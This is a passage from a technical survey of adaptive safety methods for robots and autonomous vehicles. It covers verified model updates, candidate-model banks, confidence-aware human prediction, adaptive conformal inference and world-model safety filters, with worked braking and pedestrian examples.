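A new candidate model is useful only if it comes with a controller that is safe under that model. If the braking power in the equations changed from 8 to 4 m/s² but the rule for when to brake stayed the same, the controller would brake too late to avoid the obstacle. Fulton and Platzer therefore define a verification-preserving model update as an operation that takes a model with its proof and returns a new model with a new proof. Each model contains both the physical equations and the controller.

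The equations are assumptions about the world, so engineers can revise them in response to data. Software can then derive the controller's limits again, because they follow from the equations and the safety goal. The update also edits the proof, which is a KeYmaera X script.

For a braking car, the central step of the script is the stopping-distance invariant. Replacing the braking power B with a measured number throughout the model and the script gives a new verified candidate, so the values 8, 6 and 4 give three candidates.

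Fulton and Platzer built several other updates:

- One adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the controller's safety margins to match.
- Another replaces worst-case bounds with closer approximations, and proves that the approximations are still bounds.
- A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and requires the robot to keep clear of the whole circle.
- A fourth starts without any model. It searches for linear differential equations that fit recorded data, then derives a controller and a proof.

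These calculations are computationally intensive, so Fulton and Platzer recommend doing most of them at design time. The running system then only has to choose among finished candidates.

### Acting safely under every surviving model

During operation, each candidate has its own controller monitor and its own model monitor. Model update learning repeats the following cycle:

1. Test the last step against every remaining candidate and remove each one whose model monitor fails. A removed candidate is a falsified model.
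2. Find the actions that pass the controller monitors of all remaining candidates.
3. Let the learner choose one of these actions, and carry it out.
4. Update the learner with the resulting state and reward.

The second step is the main difference from supervisory control. The system takes only actions that are safe under every candidate model, so it never has to pick one as true.

At 20 m/s, the car needs a gap of 25 m, 33.3 m or 50 m under the candidates of 8, 6 and 4 m/s² respectively, ignoring the short time between decisions. An action must be safe under all three, so the car has to keep 50 m clear. The table gives the deceleration that each candidate predicts for three braking commands.

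| Command | 8 m/s² candidate | 6 m/s² candidate | 4 m/s² candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Brake fully | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Gentle braking at 2 m/s² can't rule out any of the three models, because even the slipperiest road allows that much. However many times the car brakes gently, it must still keep 50 m clear at 20 m/s. If it brakes fully once and measures 6 m/s², it rules out the models with limits of 8 and 4 m/s², and the required gap falls to 33.3 m.

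On the same road, a command of 5 m/s² would have been enough to shorten the gap. The car would measure 5 m/s², which would rule out only the 4 m/s² candidate, and the required gap under the two remaining candidates would be 33.3 m. The gap depends on the weakest remaining candidate, so ruling out the 8 m/s² candidate would not change it.

Sensor noise makes the experiment longer. In a tenth of a second of full braking at 6 m/s², the car loses 0.6 m/s. If each speed reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, the measured loss can be off by 0.2 m/s, so a measured loss of 0.6 m/s fits all three candidates. After half a second, the candidates predict losses of 4, 3 and 2 m/s, which are far enough apart to distinguish, but by then the car has slowed from 20 to 17 m/s. This model also leaves out anyone driving behind, for whom an unexpected half-second of full braking may be dangerous.

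Until such an experiment takes place, caution limits the three-candidate car to 15.5 m/s on a dry road with only 30 m clear ahead, although 21.9 m/s would be safe. A fourth candidate of 2 m/s² for ice would double the required gap again, to 100 m. Adding candidates to cover more conditions therefore slows the car in all of them until observation rules out the additions.

### Why the true model survives

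The safety theorem assumes that one of the initial candidate models, m*, is accurate. This means that its controller has a safety proof and the real plant responds to every permitted action as the equations of m* describe. Under this assumption, every state the system reaches is safe.

Fulton and Platzer prove this by induction. Suppose that the current state is safe and m* is still in the set. The next action has passed the controller monitor of every remaining candidate, including m*. The proof for m* covers any action that passes its controller monitor, and the plant behaves as m* describes, so the next state is safe too. Because the plant behaves as m* describes, the observed step also passes the model monitor of m*, and m* stays in the set. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The proof does not require the system to identify which candidate is m*.

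The theorem also requires at least one action that is permitted under all surviving candidates in every state. The braking car meets this condition because full braking is permitted under all three candidates. A drone in a narrow corridor may not meet it if one candidate has a strong wind from the left and another has one from the right, because correcting for one wind could push the drone into a wall if the other is blowing.

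Real sensors make the assumptions harder to satisfy. A model monitor that requires exact agreement would permanently remove m* at the first noisy reading. The candidates must therefore account for measurement error, as the more tolerant tank models did, but this makes them harder to tell apart. If m* was not among the candidates from the start, the theorem provides no guarantee.

A system can stay safe without ever learning which candidate is true. For example, a car that only brakes gently can stay safe and overcautious indefinitely. Fulton and Platzer therefore add active experiments, in which the learner gives priority to safe actions that would falsify a candidate. The elimination rate, a number r between 0 and 1, sets how often the learner must choose such an experiment.

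They prove that the set shrinks to m* alone, with probability 1, if in every state and for every wrong candidate there is an action that is safe under all candidates and tells that one apart from m*. If k wrong candidates remain and each step removes one with probability r, the probability that some are left after n steps is at most

Σ C(n, j) rʲ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j steps out of n. The preprint omits these coefficients, but the sum tends to zero either way. With two wrong candidates and r = 0.5, it is about 1% after ten steps.

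The condition on actions is demanding. The three-candidate car does not satisfy it when stationary, because it cannot then perform a braking experiment. Always choosing an experiment that removes some candidate can still leave the system unable to identify the correct model. Fulton and Platzer give a counterexample in which a system can set x to 0 or 1 only once, after which x changes at rate 0, at rate 5 or at a rate equal to x. Suppose the true rate is 0. Setting x to 0 rules out the rate of 5, but the other two candidates both predict that x will stay at 0, and the system cannot set x again to separate them. Setting x to 1 would have separated all three.

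Supervisory control has the same difficulty, because a controller that works well may keep the plant so steady that the data no longer show which model is right. Prandini's *Switching Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* solves this for one type of supervisor by adding a small random signal, called dither, to the control input. The dither produces informative data and fades to zero over time, so the system eventually settles on the best controller for the actual plant without a permanent disturbance. For the car, however, small random variations in braking would fail for the same reason as gentle braking.

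### Two simulated driving tasks

Fulton and Platzer tested model update learning on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. An unknown factor p multiplied the commanded acceleration, so the car responded more or less strongly than the basic model predicted. Each training episode had a new random p, fixed for the episode's 100 steps. The candidate models came from two model updates, one that added p to the equations and one that replaced p with particular values.

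Over 1,000 episodes, model update learning had no safety violations. It had 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control and collected much more reward. This suggests that using candidate models with proofs is safer than unproved speculation, at least when the type of error is known in advance. But Fulton and Platzer made sure the set of candidates contained the true model, so the experiment confirms the theorem without testing that assumption, which is its main one. They also ran the experiment in a simulation with simplified timing and translated the monitors into Python by hand.

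In the other task, a car crosses an intersection with another car in it and then meets a pedestrian near a crosswalk. She may keep walking along the pavement or turn into the crosswalk at any point along its width. A candidate that was false at the intersection may be true at the crosswalk, so removing it permanently would be dangerous. The software therefore restores all the candidates whenever the car finishes one part of the journey. This preserves the guarantee if every state in which one part can end is a safe starting state for the next. Fulton and Platzer present the task as a demonstration and report no crash figures for it.

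The crosswalk example also shows why active experiments work better on brakes than on people. Until the pedestrian turns or walks past the crosswalk, her movements fit several candidate models, and no use of the brakes is certain to reveal which is correct, so the car has to remain cautious until then.

### Replacing the list with bounds

When a system keeps a list of separate values for an unknown quantity, the true value may lie between two of them. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace the list with bounds that tighten as measurements arrive. Designers prove the controller safe with a single proof that covers every possible value of the bounds, so the system does not need a new proof when the bounds tighten.

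One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. A commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The controller maintains a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the brakes are certain to deliver at least

θ_low · B − φ_high

For the car with B = 8 m/s² and φ = 0, a lower bound of 0.5 on θ guarantees braking of at least 4 m/s², so the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. Once measurements raise the bound to 0.75, the guaranteed braking rises to 6 m/s² and the distance falls to 33.3 m. Feng and colleagues require that tightening a bound never shrink the set of states the controller treats as safe. Otherwise, a tighter bound could leave the system in a state with no approved action.

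In this model, gentle braking reveals θ when the brakes are weak. With θ = 0.75, a command of 2 m/s² produces only 1.5 m/s². On a slippery road, the same command still produces the full 2 m/s², because the loss of grip limits only the maximum deceleration. A car that expected weak brakes but met a wet road would conclude that θ was 1 and rely on a maximum of 8 m/s², which it could not reach. Bounds cover every value between two candidates, but only for the type of error that the designer chose.

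Feng and colleagues also deal with noisy measurements statistically. Suppose an acceleration sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². To limit the chance of a false bound to one in a million, the controller has to allow a margin of 0.95 m/s² on a single reading. Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the margin to 0.19 m/s². Each new bound uses up part of the total probability of failure that the designer will tolerate.

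This calculation is valid only if the learner cannot pick favourable readings. The learner must therefore weight the measurements independently of their values, and it must not reuse a reading in a later control cycle.

Another version of the train runs on a track whose slope is unknown and varies from place to place, so a measurement describes the slope at only one position. Designers assume a limit k on how much the slope's effect can change per metre. The software loosens its bound on that effect at a rate of k times the train's speed, so earlier measurements gradually become less informative as the train moves on. The method handles gradual change simply, but a sudden transition from dry asphalt to ice would break the assumed limit.

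### Letting discarded models return

To handle abrupt changes, a system can judge its candidate models on recent data only. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) scores a large bank of models by their squared prediction errors over the last few control steps, so a model that failed earlier can return as soon as it fits again.

Their safety filter uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive or zero in the safe set and negative outside it. In its simplest form, the filter accepts a command only if

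h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. This prevents h from falling below zero, but the next state has to come from a model. At each step, the filter therefore retains every candidate whose score is within a tolerance η of the best score. It then chooses the command closest to what the main controller wanted that meets the condition under all retained candidates. With η = 0, it trusts the best-fitting model, much as supervisory control does. With a large enough η, it guards against the whole bank.

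The best-fitting model can be unsafe, as the car example shows. Suppose the brakes deliver 5.1 m/s², which is not in the list. The 6 m/s² candidate fits slightly better than the 4 m/s² one, but it predicts a stopping distance of only 33.3 m when the car needs 39.2 m. Over five steps of 0.1 s, the two candidates' summed squared speed errors differ by only 0.02, so a tolerance of 0.03 retains both. The car then keeps 50 m clear, as the 4 m/s² candidate requires, and can stop safely.

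AL-Sunni and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. It requires the filter to always retain a candidate whose predictions about the barrier are no more optimistic than the real plant's behavior, but the bank need not contain the true model. The theorem also assumes that some command always satisfies all the conditions and that a sudden change does not itself make the state unsafe. It does not give the right value of η, because the filter cannot determine which candidate is pessimistic enough. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose η by experiment.

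In simulation, a small drone flew through five gates between obstacles. The wind reversed without warning three times, and an unknown payload increased the drone's mass by 30%. The bank held 11,341 models, none of which matched the true wind, drag and payload. Each method flew the drone from the same 26 starting points.

| Safety filter | Stayed safe | Reached the goal | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
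| Given the true parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank of candidates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three filters that continuously estimate the disturbance | 62–88% | 92–100% | 62–88% |
| Worst-case bounds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The bank succeeded with all three tolerances tested. Raising η from 0 to 0.05 made the drone more cautious, increasing its typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm, but it still completed its task. The worst-case filter kept the drone safe only by making it climb out of the test area within 0.35 s and never return.

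That result overstates how much caution hurts performance, because the worst-case filter controlled only the total thrust, while the bank and the three estimating filters could also tilt the drone to steer around obstacles. The estimating filters were also at a disadvantage because they treated the payload as an outside force, whereas the bank included the payload's effect on how the drone responds to thrust.

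In flight tests past an obstacle in a fan's wind, a drone using a bank of 250,000 models stayed in the safe set in all eight runs, while a fixed model failed in six of eight. A small race car using 10,000 tyre models completed its laps on both slippery plastic and rubber tyres, while the fixed-model controller crashed on both. These tests show that a large bank can run fast enough on real machines. But they all used η = 0, so they tested rapid selection of the best-fitting model, not protection when several models are plausible.

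The moving window has a drawback for the braking car. Once the car's record of hard braking is older than the window, all three candidates fit the recent data equally well, and the required gap returns to 50 m until the car brakes hard again. There may also be no command that satisfies every retained candidate. When this happened in the drone simulation, the software passed on the main controller's command unfiltered. Every collision observed with the three estimating filters came right after this step.

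## Keeping one model and trusting it less as its errors grow

A bank of candidate models protects a system only if some candidate is right, or at least pessimistic enough. Engineers can draw up such a bank for brakes or wind, but not for a person crossing a room, who may be looking for a misplaced object, pacing while on the phone or walking round a spill. Nor can they list all the ways a neural network that simulates a robot's surroundings might be wrong.

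A system with only one model can still track how well that model has been predicting, using a number called model confidence. If a person keeps moving in ways the model rated as unlikely, confidence falls and the forecast deserves less weight. The system can then widen its safety margins, and narrow them again when the predictions improve. It can do this without working out why the predictions were wrong.

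### What it costs to assume the worst

A designer could instead treat people as opponents rather than predict what they will do. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) describes this as a zero-sum game in which the robot commits to a plan and the person answers with the most harmful response. A plan that is safe against that response is safe against every other response. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game for formal verification. A player called Angel makes the controller's choices, a player called Demon makes the environment's, and a control policy wins only if it succeeds whatever Demon does.

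This gives a stronger guarantee than any forecast can, because it depends only on physical limits such as a top walking speed. But the area to avoid grows quickly. If a person starts in the middle of a 3.66 m by 3.66 m room and walks at up to 1 m/s, within two seconds she could reach 88% of the floor. A drone that must avoid that area can use only the corners.

In the extreme case, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that milder forms occur in less dense crowds, for example when a self-driving car creeps across an intersection.

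*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) measured the drawback in a simulation of a robot car merging into a roundabout near a human-driven car. A safety monitor overrode the robot's planner whenever the other driver might be able to force a collision. One version of the monitor guarded against everything the other car could physically do. Another guarded only against manoeuvres that were reasonably likely under a model of the driver, and widened this range as confidence in the model fell. Each row of the table gives averages over 20 simulated merges.

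| Simulated driver | Override rate, worst case | Override rate, confidence-aware | Gain in robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Behaves roughly as modelled | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Ignores the robot car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |

The robot never collided under either monitor. With the driver who ignored the robot, the confidence-aware monitor became almost as cautious as the worst-case one. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate but kept the driver model, the robot collided with this driver in 25% of runs. So the driver model made the robot more efficient, and the confidence estimate kept it safe when that model was wrong.

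Christie and Losey propose a simpler compromise, in which the robot considers only human actions within a distance λ of its forecast. In their simulations with up to ten people, a larger λ led to fewer collisions and longer routes. But the designer sets λ in advance, so a small λ stays small even if people start to depart from the forecast.

### A person who is only roughly predictable

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, showed how a robot can adjust its caution during operation. They start from a standard model of noisily rational behaviour, in which people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones. If a person is in state x, the probability that she takes action u is

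P(u | x; β) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′))

where the sum runs over all her possible actions u′. Q measures how well an action serves her presumed goal. For someone walking to a known place, Q is minus the length of her route if she starts with that step.

The coefficient β sets how strongly she prefers good actions. Suppose the goal is 5 m straight ahead. A 1 m step towards it keeps the whole route at 5 m, while a 1 m step to the side makes it 6.1 m. With β = 10, the forward step is about 59,000 times as likely as the sidestep. With β = 0.05, it is only 6% more likely. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely.

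Cognitive scientists call β the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as model confidence. A person who walks around a puddle of coffee is behaving sensibly, and her path seems irrational only if the robot's map lacks the puddle. A low β therefore reflects an error in the robot's model, not in her reasoning.

The robot cannot observe β, so it keeps a belief, b(β), which gives a probability to each of about ten possible values. After each observed action u, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

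new b(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′)

Take a simplified robot with only two values of β, high and low, and a person with five possible moves. Under high confidence, she steps straight towards her goal with probability 0.96 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.01. Under low confidence, each move has probability 0.2. The robot starts with a belief of 0.9 in high confidence and 0.1 in low confidence, and the person steps to the side. The belief in low confidence becomes

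0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.020 / 0.029 = 0.69

A second sidestep raises the robot's belief in low confidence to 0.98. The robot averages the two versions of the model, weighted by their probabilities, so its forecast changes with this belief. The forecast chance of a sidestep is 2.9% at the start, 14% after one sidestep and 20% after two. If the person then walks straight on, the belief in low confidence falls to 0.29 after three steps.

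Fisac and colleagues also reduce the weight of old observations, as supervisory control does, by moving the belief slightly towards an even split after each update. Without this shift, it would take more than 50 sidesteps in a row to reverse the belief after 100 straight steps. If each shift moves the belief a tenth of the way to an even split, the probability of low confidence never starts a cycle below 0.05, and a single sidestep raises it to at least 0.51.

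### From the forecast to a flight path

To look further ahead, the robot applies the same probabilities again at every predicted position. In the example, with high confidence, there is an 88% chance that the next three steps all go straight ahead. With low confidence, that chance is less than 1% and the remaining probability is spread over the surrounding floor, so the planner has to keep the robot away from a much larger area.

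The robot may also stray from its own planned path, for instance in a gust of wind. A method called FaSTrack calculates in advance a set E that contains every possible tracking error. For each point on the planned path, Fisac and colleagues define H as the set of human positions that would cause a collision with a robot somewhere within E of that point. The collision probability at that moment then satisfies

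P(collision) ≤ P(person is in H)

The planner rejects any point at which the right-hand side exceeds 1%.

This bound applies to single points. To estimate the risk of a whole path in real time, the planner uses the highest risk at any one point, which can be too low. A path with ten points at 0.9% each passes the test, although its true collision risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate tends to be too low and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

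The bound also depends on the human model. Even at β = 0, the model describes someone who wanders at random, not one who chases the drone, so low confidence is a weaker safeguard than the worst-case game.

### Sixteen walkers and a coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that was flying to a goal in the same space. They compared a quadcopter using their method with two whose confidence was fixed, one at β = 0.05 and one at β = 10.

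When people walked straight to a goal that the quadcopters knew, all three quadcopters performed similarly. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the quadcopters' map, the one that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person. It also reached its goal sooner. When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three quadcopters kept similar distances, but the one that updated its confidence finished several seconds faster. The team also flew a small real drone around a walking person as a demonstration.

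Surprisingly, a quadcopter that always had low confidence in its model came closer to people than one that adjusted its confidence. One possible reason is that a very broad forecast makes every place look safe. If a person were equally likely to be anywhere in a room 3.66 m square, the chance of finding her in a given 0.3 m square, the size of the drone's keep-out zone, would be 0.67%. Ignoring tracking error, that is below the 1% threshold, so the planner could send the drone anywhere.

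A planner can avoid this by working with sets instead of probabilities. It discards actions that have very low probability under the model and guards against all the others equally, so lower confidence can only enlarge the area to avoid. The monitor in the roundabout works this way, as does the predictor in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019). In that paper's test, the robot's model included two possible goals, but the person walked straight between them. A robot that used ordinary Bayesian inference about the goals collided with her because it assigned too little probability to her path. The set-based version still treated that path as possible and went round her.

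The recorded walks also contained no evidence of how people respond to a robot, and the human model assumes that they ignore it. Fisac and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a small drone that should stay out of people's way, but it works less well in traffic. Tian and colleagues tried a confidence-aware monitor whose model ignored the robot's influence on the other driver. Since the driver did react, the model kept predicting badly and confidence in it stayed low. Updating the confidence prevents a poor model from causing collisions but does not improve its predictions, and the override rate was 24.7, about the same as under the worst-case monitor.

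### How long confidence takes to return

Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot needs to regain confidence. They considered a predictor that initially assigns a 90% probability to a person moving at random, when she is actually walking nearly straight. Raising the probability of the correct description to 90% takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds. It is fastest when she walks perfectly straight and slowest when she keeps veering 15 degrees off course, which the correct description only just allows.

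A robot can crash if it stops being cautious before it has learned enough. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) simulated a self-driving car turning left while an oncoming driver might turn or go straight. The car first followed a plan that was safe in both cases, then switched to a plan for the more likely one. The table shows results for a car that initially treated both cases as equally likely.

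| When the car stops guarding against both | Closest distance between cars | Remaining distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| After a fixed 0.33 s | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| After the calculated worst-case learning time | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |

The negative distance means that the cars overlapped on average across the runs. Waiting for the worst-case learning time kept them apart, and the robot had half as far left to go as it did under permanent caution. The calculation still assumes that the driver will do one of the two things in the model.

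### Confidence in a neural network

The walking model needs a list of goals and a formula for how people pursue them. Modern driving software more often uses a neural network that learns from recorded traffic. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, extend model confidence to such networks. They use Trajectron++, which takes a road map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles and predicts a normal distribution over each driver's steering and acceleration, with a mean μ and covariance Σ. Their method replaces the distribution by

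N(μ, Σ/β)

with β between 0.03 and 1. At β = 1, the network's forecast is unchanged. At β = 0.03, its standard deviation is 5.8 times as large. A Bayesian update moves β down when the driver does something that the network rated as unlikely.

Each new β changes the set of places the other car could reach in the next three seconds. Calculating this set from scratch is too slow for a moving car, so Nakamura and Bansal train a second neural network in advance to produce it for any range of steering and acceleration. A collision check then takes about 4 milliseconds.

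They tested the method on two recorded traffic scenes that were unlike most of the network's training data. In one, a stationary car began a U-turn from the far right lane as the robot car approached at 21 m/s. Trajectron++ predicted that the car would stay put or creep forward. In the other, a driver ran a stop sign while the cars around it waited, and the network predicted that this driver would wait too. The table shows how far the robot car was from its stop line when it detected the danger.

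| Scene | Network alone | With model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 10.49 m, crashed | 52.46 m, stopped |
| Stop sign | 5.83 m, crashed | 47.8 m, stopped |

The car needs 22 m to stop from 21 m/s even at its maximum braking of 10 m/s², so the network's own forecast showed the danger too late. With the earlier warning, braking at less than half the maximum rate was enough.

This evidence is promising but limited, because Nakamura and Bansal picked the two scenes for the network's likely failure there and tuned the lower limit of β by hand until the car behaved well in both. The method also does not guard against everything a driver might do. For each control, the reachable set allows for only the middle 7.5% of the network's distribution at full confidence, widening to about 41% of the original distribution at β = 0.03.

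Slow computation has been another obstacle. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier versions of the walking model handled at most two people and were so slow that the robots had to move slowly too. Lu and colleagues estimate β and the person's goal together, and represent the forecast by many simulated walkers that a graphics processor moves in parallel. This produces 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as many as an equivalent program on an ordinary processor. They used this method to steer a real robot among several people with different goals.

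### Error bounds that follow the errors

All these methods need a model that gives a probability for each action, and they are only as good as those probabilities. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors instead, and it works for any model. Suppose a system has recorded 99 prediction errors, and a new one comes from the same conditions. If all 100 errors are ranked by size, the new one is equally likely to take any place, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the recorded errors.

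The calculation requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A robot that moves from a dry floor to a wet one breaks this assumption, because its errors grow after the change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the bound after every prediction. The designer chooses a target miss rate α, for example 0.2. In cycle t, the bound is the value that a fraction 1 − α_t of the recorded errors do not exceed. The software then updates

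α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the new error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.2 and a step size γ of 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which raises the next bound. A covered error increases α_t by 0.01, which lowers the bound slightly. These changes cancel out when one prediction in five is a miss, which is the target rate.

Suppose a robot has 100 recorded position errors, spread evenly from 0.01 m to 1 m, so the bound is 1 − α_t metres. Conditions then change, and every new error is 0.9 m. For simplicity, the list of recorded errors stays fixed.

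| Cycle | α_t | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 m | miss |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 m | miss |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 m | miss |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.92 m | covered |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.91 m | covered |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.90 m | covered |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.89 m | miss |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 m | covered |

From then on, one cycle in five is a miss. A larger step size would have shortened the opening run of misses but made the bound swing more widely afterwards.

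Gibbs and Candès prove that over any T cycles, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof uses the fact that α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If α_t falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite by definition, so the next error cannot be a miss and α_t rises again. A similar argument applies when α_t exceeds one. Each miss and each covered error changes α_t by a known amount, so the proportion of misses cannot move far from the target without pushing α_t out of this range.

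The result holds wherever the errors come from, but only for the long-run average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a weaker guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction gives. In the example, the formula comes to 17/T, so after 100 cycles the miss rate could still be anywhere from 3% to 37%. The misses may also cluster just after a change, when a robot most needs the bound to hold.

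A method can also reach the target rate with useless bounds. If every new error in the example were 1.2 m, larger than any on record, the robot would miss five times and the bound would then become infinite. From then on, four cycles with an infinite bound would alternate with one cycle with a bound of 0.99 m, which the error would exceed, so the miss rate in this pattern would be exactly 20%.

### When a robot's world model is wrong

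*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to robots that use a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next from camera images and the robot's actions. The network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next list instead of every pixel.

Another network, trained on simulations from the world model, learns a safety value V for each state. V is negative if the robot will fail from that state whatever it does. A safety filter checks V for the predicted next state and hands control to a cautious safety policy if V is too low. If the world model is wrong, V can be wrong too, and the filter may act too late.

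Their method adds four steps to each control cycle:

1. Measure the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the new camera image produces.
2. Add this error to the record and update the error bound.
3. Search all latent states within that bound of the next prediction for the one with the lowest V.
4. Use this lowest value in the safety filter.

Accurate predictions keep the search area small, so the filter rarely interferes. As prediction errors grow, the filter accounts for worse possibilities. Cao and Bansal cap the search radius because states far from the prediction may be physically impossible. The radius starts at this cap, and the filter becomes less restrictive as data arrive.

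The first test of the method used a simulated car that crosses a slippery zone near an obstacle. In the zone, the car travels 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicts, because the model was trained on 1,500 drives without such a zone. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, the filter intervened early, and the safety policy steered the car clear of the obstacle. With three other safety filters, the car crashed.

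One of these filters, UNISafe, uses an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the same quantity. If their predictions differ, it treats the situation as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe. In the slippery zone, the networks were all wrong in the same way, so the disagreement score was no higher than outside the zone and stayed below the alarm threshold until the crash. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether the safety value is consistent with the target used to train it. Both numbers come from the same faulty world model, so they can match each other without matching the real car. Prediction error avoids this problem because it compares the model's prediction with a new observation.

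Cao and Bansal then simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When they made the model worse by changing its time step or delaying its camera images, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures, but it flagged so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished, because the main controller had not learned to resume after an interruption. They argue that an unfinished task is less harmful than a broken vase.

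The hardware tests used a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Over 480 runs, the team replayed recorded throws, half of which had originally missed, and counted how many failures each filter prevented.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | All four filters prevented many failures |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe prevented many; the other two prevented few |
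| Camera images delayed by ten frames | The best competing filter prevented half as many as Cao and Bansal's |

The ensemble probably treated the delayed images as normal, since each was a familiar view that arrived too late. The replays favoured UNISafe in one respect, because the arm followed recorded commands and could not drift into the unfamiliar states that had made it stall in simulation.

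These experiments are good evidence that prediction error can reveal faults that an ensemble misses. They do not establish that the robot is safe, and Cao and Bansal state that their method offers no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the search radius. With the settings from the hardware tests, there is at least a 75% probability that this happens in no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of cycles, where T is the number of cycles in the run. For a ten-second run at the arm's 15 cycles a second, the limit is 56%.

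V may be wrong even in a cycle where the error is within the radius. The search corrects for an error in the next state, but V also depends on everything that happens afterwards, which the same world model predicts. In the slippery zone, V would evaluate each state as if the car were about to return to its normal speed.

The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded runs that set the cap. A filter can break this assumption by intervening, because its recovery manoeuvres may lead to situations absent from the recorded runs. The method reacts only to errors that have already occurred, so a car that has braked only gently gets no warning of a wet road.

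## Rewriting the assumptions and deriving a new controller

When the world does something that the specification ruled out, some engineers prefer to change the specification and let software derive a controller that is correct for the new one. This is a more direct response than lowering confidence in a model or discarding candidate models. In the first case the robot still plans with the same model, and in the second it can choose only among the models its designers listed.

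This approach is attractive because its outcome is explicit. After the repair, anyone can read what the system now assumes and still guarantees, and a tool has checked that a controller can meet those guarantees. The system can also continue its task, which a fallback usually suspends. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) object that controllers designed for general robustness give no precise control over which guarantees weaken, or how far. For example, it matters whether a mine's pump controller gives up its guarantee against flooding or the one against explosions.

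### A game against the environment

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification. The tool treats the task as a game. In each round, the environment sets the values that the sensors read, such as whether a door is open, and the system responds with an action. The system wins if the whole run, which may never end, satisfies

Ass → Gua

A specification requires the system to meet its guarantees whenever the assumptions about the environment hold. It is realisable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it in every possible environment. That strategy is the controller, so engineers can replace a controller by editing the specification and running the synthesis tool again.

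Specifications use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true at every step, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later step. The combination □◇p means that p is true infinitely often.

Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Roboticists therefore often use a restricted form called Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). It allows conditions on how the game starts, rules for which moves are legal at each step, and goals that must recur forever. The recurring goals have the form

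(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ)

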